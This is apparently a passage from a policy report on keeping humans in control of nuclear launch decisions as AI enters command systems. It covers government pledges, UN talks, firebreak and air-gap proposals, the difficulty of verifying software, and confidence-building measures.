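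| Commitment | Functions it covers | Does it require independent information or time to refuse? | Whom it binds | How a breach might show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, British and French statements | Informing and executing decisions, where "critical" | No | The three governments, politically | Legislative hearings or leaks |
| American law of 2024 | Executing the president's decisions | No | The US government | Congressional oversight |
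| Biden–Xi understanding | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | The United States and China, politically | No agreed method |
| Political Declaration, current text | No specifically nuclear function | No | Sixty countries, voluntarily | No agreed method for nuclear forces |
| Russia's 2026 report | "The field of nuclear weapons", without details | No | Russia, politically | No agreed method |
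| UN resolution of 2025 | All of nuclear command, control and communications | No, though it warns about shortened response times | Nobody, legally | Voluntary reports, which may omit it |

India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have made none of these commitments, either alone or with another nuclear power. This is a serious gap, because *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that the states most tempted to automate may be those that feel highly vulnerable, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan.

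Later UN meetings did not fill the gap. In June 2026 governments and non-governmental groups held three days of informal talks in Geneva. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the talks as the first UN gathering on military AI and international security, and Kimball calls them inconclusive. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that separate talks on autonomous weapons ended in November without a firm commitment. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026), the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states on 4 December to ensure human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

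### Which human, and when

A state could keep most of these promises and still have a dangerous system. Perimeter may satisfy Russia's pledge if, as Valery Yarynich said, officers in a bunker make the final decision, even though they would have little information except what the system gave them. Launching a Poseidon on a journey of several days would also be a human decision if a leader ordered it, whether or not anyone could cancel the attack along the way.

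"Human control" can also mean the leader's control over everyone else. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that an autocrat who distrusts the armed forces may want algorithms because they reduce the number of people who could disobey. In that sense, replacing launch crews with software would strengthen human control. Russia's report emphasises strict control by the highest military and political leadership, which would not rule out replacing the crews.

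### Proposals for making control operational

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) called for agreements that would turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. Kimball's remarks of July 2026 contain the most specific proposals. One is a "firebreak", an automatic barrier in the command system that blocks any step leading to nuclear use unless a person approves it. Kimball would also allow no physical connection between early-warning software and the systems that authorise a launch, and would bar AI from choosing targets for nuclear war plans or revising them during a war.

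A physical gap would prevent a program from firing missiles by itself, which would eliminate the 26 per cent risk of a mistaken launch over 30 years in the automatic version of the false-alarm example. It would give much less protection against a false warning that people believed. In June 1980 American bomber crews started their engines because of false data on a screen, although nothing connected the screen to their aircraft. The ban on AI in target selection would extend human control to the preparation of options, but it would also deny leaders any better options that software might find.

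Kimball's proposal to abandon plans for prompt retaliation would give people more time. A government might accept a smaller step, such as promising not to launch until a second kind of sensor, with different software, had confirmed the attack. In the earlier timetable, B's radars reported at minute 10 and its leader could wait until minute 20, so B could promise to wait until minute 15 and still save its silo missiles from an ICBM attack. The same promise would mean giving up launching on warning against missiles from a nearby submarine, which could land by minute 15. A state with well-hidden submarines could make that promise more easily than one without them.

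Kimball also wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly to a standing group of government experts on the AI tools in their command systems and their safeguards. In September Kimball added independent audits to the proposal. Reports would at least show which functions a government considered critical, and could prompt questions if they were later contradicted. Audits would provide stronger evidence, but the auditors would need access to systems that governments keep secret even from most of their own officials.

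### Why inspectors could not simply check the software

Inspectors have usually verified nuclear agreements by counting or measuring objects. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. It banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent measurement for the harm an AI system might do, since methods for interpreting a model's internal workings don't yet give conclusive results.

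Even if inspectors understood a program perfectly, they might not be able to tell whether humans would stay in control. Suppose B shows them a program that only advises officers. The inspectors record its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. They can later confirm that a file is the one they inspected, but not that B has no other program. B could install a different version after they left, or connect the approved program's output to a launcher so that the same software triggers a launch instead of advising officers.

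B would also have good reason to refuse the inspection. Anyone who learned how its launch orders travel and which programs process them might learn how to stop the orders, lowering the chance that B could retaliate. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that disclosure could also help rivals make their own AI more reliable and so more effective. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* cautions that countries may have no way to verify human control over one another's weapons.

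### What outsiders can check

Launchers are much easier to check than software, because building 80 more silos would take a long time and leave visible traces, while an engineer could change a launch program in seconds without leaving any. Kimball proposes that the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT freeze their numbers of strategic launchers. The United States and Russia each have fewer than 800, China has an estimated 550 including empty silos, and Britain and France have about 96 between them. Satellites and other remote means could do much of the checking.

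| What A wants to know | What A could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| How many weapons B has | Silos, submarines and known launchers | Hidden mobile launchers and the warheads inside missiles |
| How quickly B could fire | Submarines at sea, launchers outside garrisons and some warhead storage | Orders and launch authority that B has kept secret |
| Whether B's officers practise refusing false alarms | Exercises that B lets observers attend | Whether the officers would act the same way in a real crisis |
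| What B's missiles can do | Flight tests | Software that B installs afterwards |
| Whether a machine could order a launch | Public policy, budgets and B's own reports | The software in use and its connections |

Tests of a missile system may not show outsiders what would trigger a launch. Outsiders could watch the flights of Perimeter's command missiles, but couldn't tell from them whether a person or a sensor would launch the missiles in a war. Exercises have a similar weakness, because a government can show observers a careful procedure and use another in wartime. Shanahan considers exercises and war games crucial but insufficient for judging AI in nuclear command, even within one's own country, because no current simulation captures the whole system in a real crisis.

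Physical limits on readiness can make some uncertainty about software less important. If B kept its warheads in separate storage and needed six hours to mount them, no program could launch a nuclear missile within minutes of a false alarm. A would need evidence about the storage sites rather than the program. But silos and garrisoned launchers would be more exposed to a surprise attack, and mounting the warheads in a crisis could look like preparation for a first strike.

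### Notifications and an agreement on incidents

Confidence-building measures reduce the risk of accidental war through information and agreed procedures, usually without limiting weapons. Advance notice of missile tests is one of the simplest. Suppose a third of B's false alarms come from real but harmless launches, and notifications let its warning system dismiss 90 per cent of those. False alarms would fall by 30 per cent. If B's officers reject 95 per cent of false alarms, the risk of a mistaken launch over 30 years would fall from 1.5 to about 1 per cent. B would not need to know anything about A's software, but it would still have to check that a notified launch followed the expected path.

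Russia's NPT report lists notifications and communication lines among the measures Russia will continue. *Messages from Moscow* finds Russia much less interested in new measures. The report denies that more transparency automatically reduces risk, and Russia doesn't intend to pursue such measures through the group of five nuclear powers.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an "autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on a Cold War agreement about encounters between American and Soviet ships. The Cold War agreement used notifications and shared information to prevent misunderstandings, though Horowitz thinks it only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. The new agreement would give governments a forum for exchanging information about autonomous systems, especially deployed ones.

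Such an agreement would be most useful for drones and ships that might stray or collide near a rival's forces. Suppose one of B's underwater drones turns towards A's submarine base. If B waits until then to explain that the software has failed, A may suspect a lie. A would have more reason to believe B if B had announced the drone's patrol area and purpose weeks earlier and the two had agreed on how to report a fault. But A still couldn't observe how autonomous the drone was, and B could use the procedure to disguise a deliberate approach. Horowitz expects the agreement to work best in peacetime.

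Governments could also share safety methods, such as a modern equivalent of the electronic locks on nuclear weapons. They would accept this most easily if a method made a rival's weapons safer without making them more effective. Horowitz acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to do this for AI.

### Whether an unverifiable pledge is worth anything

A government can make an unverifiable pledge even if it intends to break it. Suppose again that A sees a 20 per cent chance that B has automated its launches, and that a government that hasn't automated would make the pledge 90 per cent of the time. If a government that has automated would make the pledge just as often, A's estimate should stay at 20 per cent after B makes it. If such a government would make the pledge 60 per cent of the time, the estimate should fall to about 14 per cent, and if only 10 per cent of the time, to about 3 per cent.

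The value of the pledge therefore depends on how much lying would harm B. Legislators, journalists and officers who object can make a secret difficult to keep, so a pledge should generally be better evidence in a country where they can speak freely. A government that wants automation to deter its rivals has to let them know about it, and a pledge of human control would contradict that message. This reasoning fails if the government keeps the system secret, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter.

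The main reply to the sceptics is that governments want to control their weapons anyway. Leaders don't like to limit their own options in a war, and Horowitz adds that militaries want systems that work and that they have procedures for testing them. These motives make B's promise about launch authority fairly believable. They also mean that A learns less from the promise, because A would have expected B to keep that authority even if B had promised nothing.

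Self-interest offers less protection elsewhere in the command system. A leader might welcome faster assessments and ready-made options without noticing how much they had narrowed the decision. A War on the Rocks article argues that ruling out a machine takeover of nuclear weapons does little to reduce the real risks of unintended launch. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) finds that existing initiatives don't adequately address AI that supports decisions. A specific promise of independent sensors and minimum waiting times would add more protection here, because a government's own officers and auditors could hold it to a definite standard, even if outsiders could check only part of the promise.

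B's reasons for keeping humans in control also depend on what A does. Horowitz expects states to take fewer risks with AI when they are more confident that they could retaliate after an attack. If A builds a force that can follow all of B's submarines, B may become more interested in automatic launch, whatever it has signed. A could do more to keep people in charge of B's missiles by leaving some of those submarines safe from tracking than by obtaining another general statement about human control.
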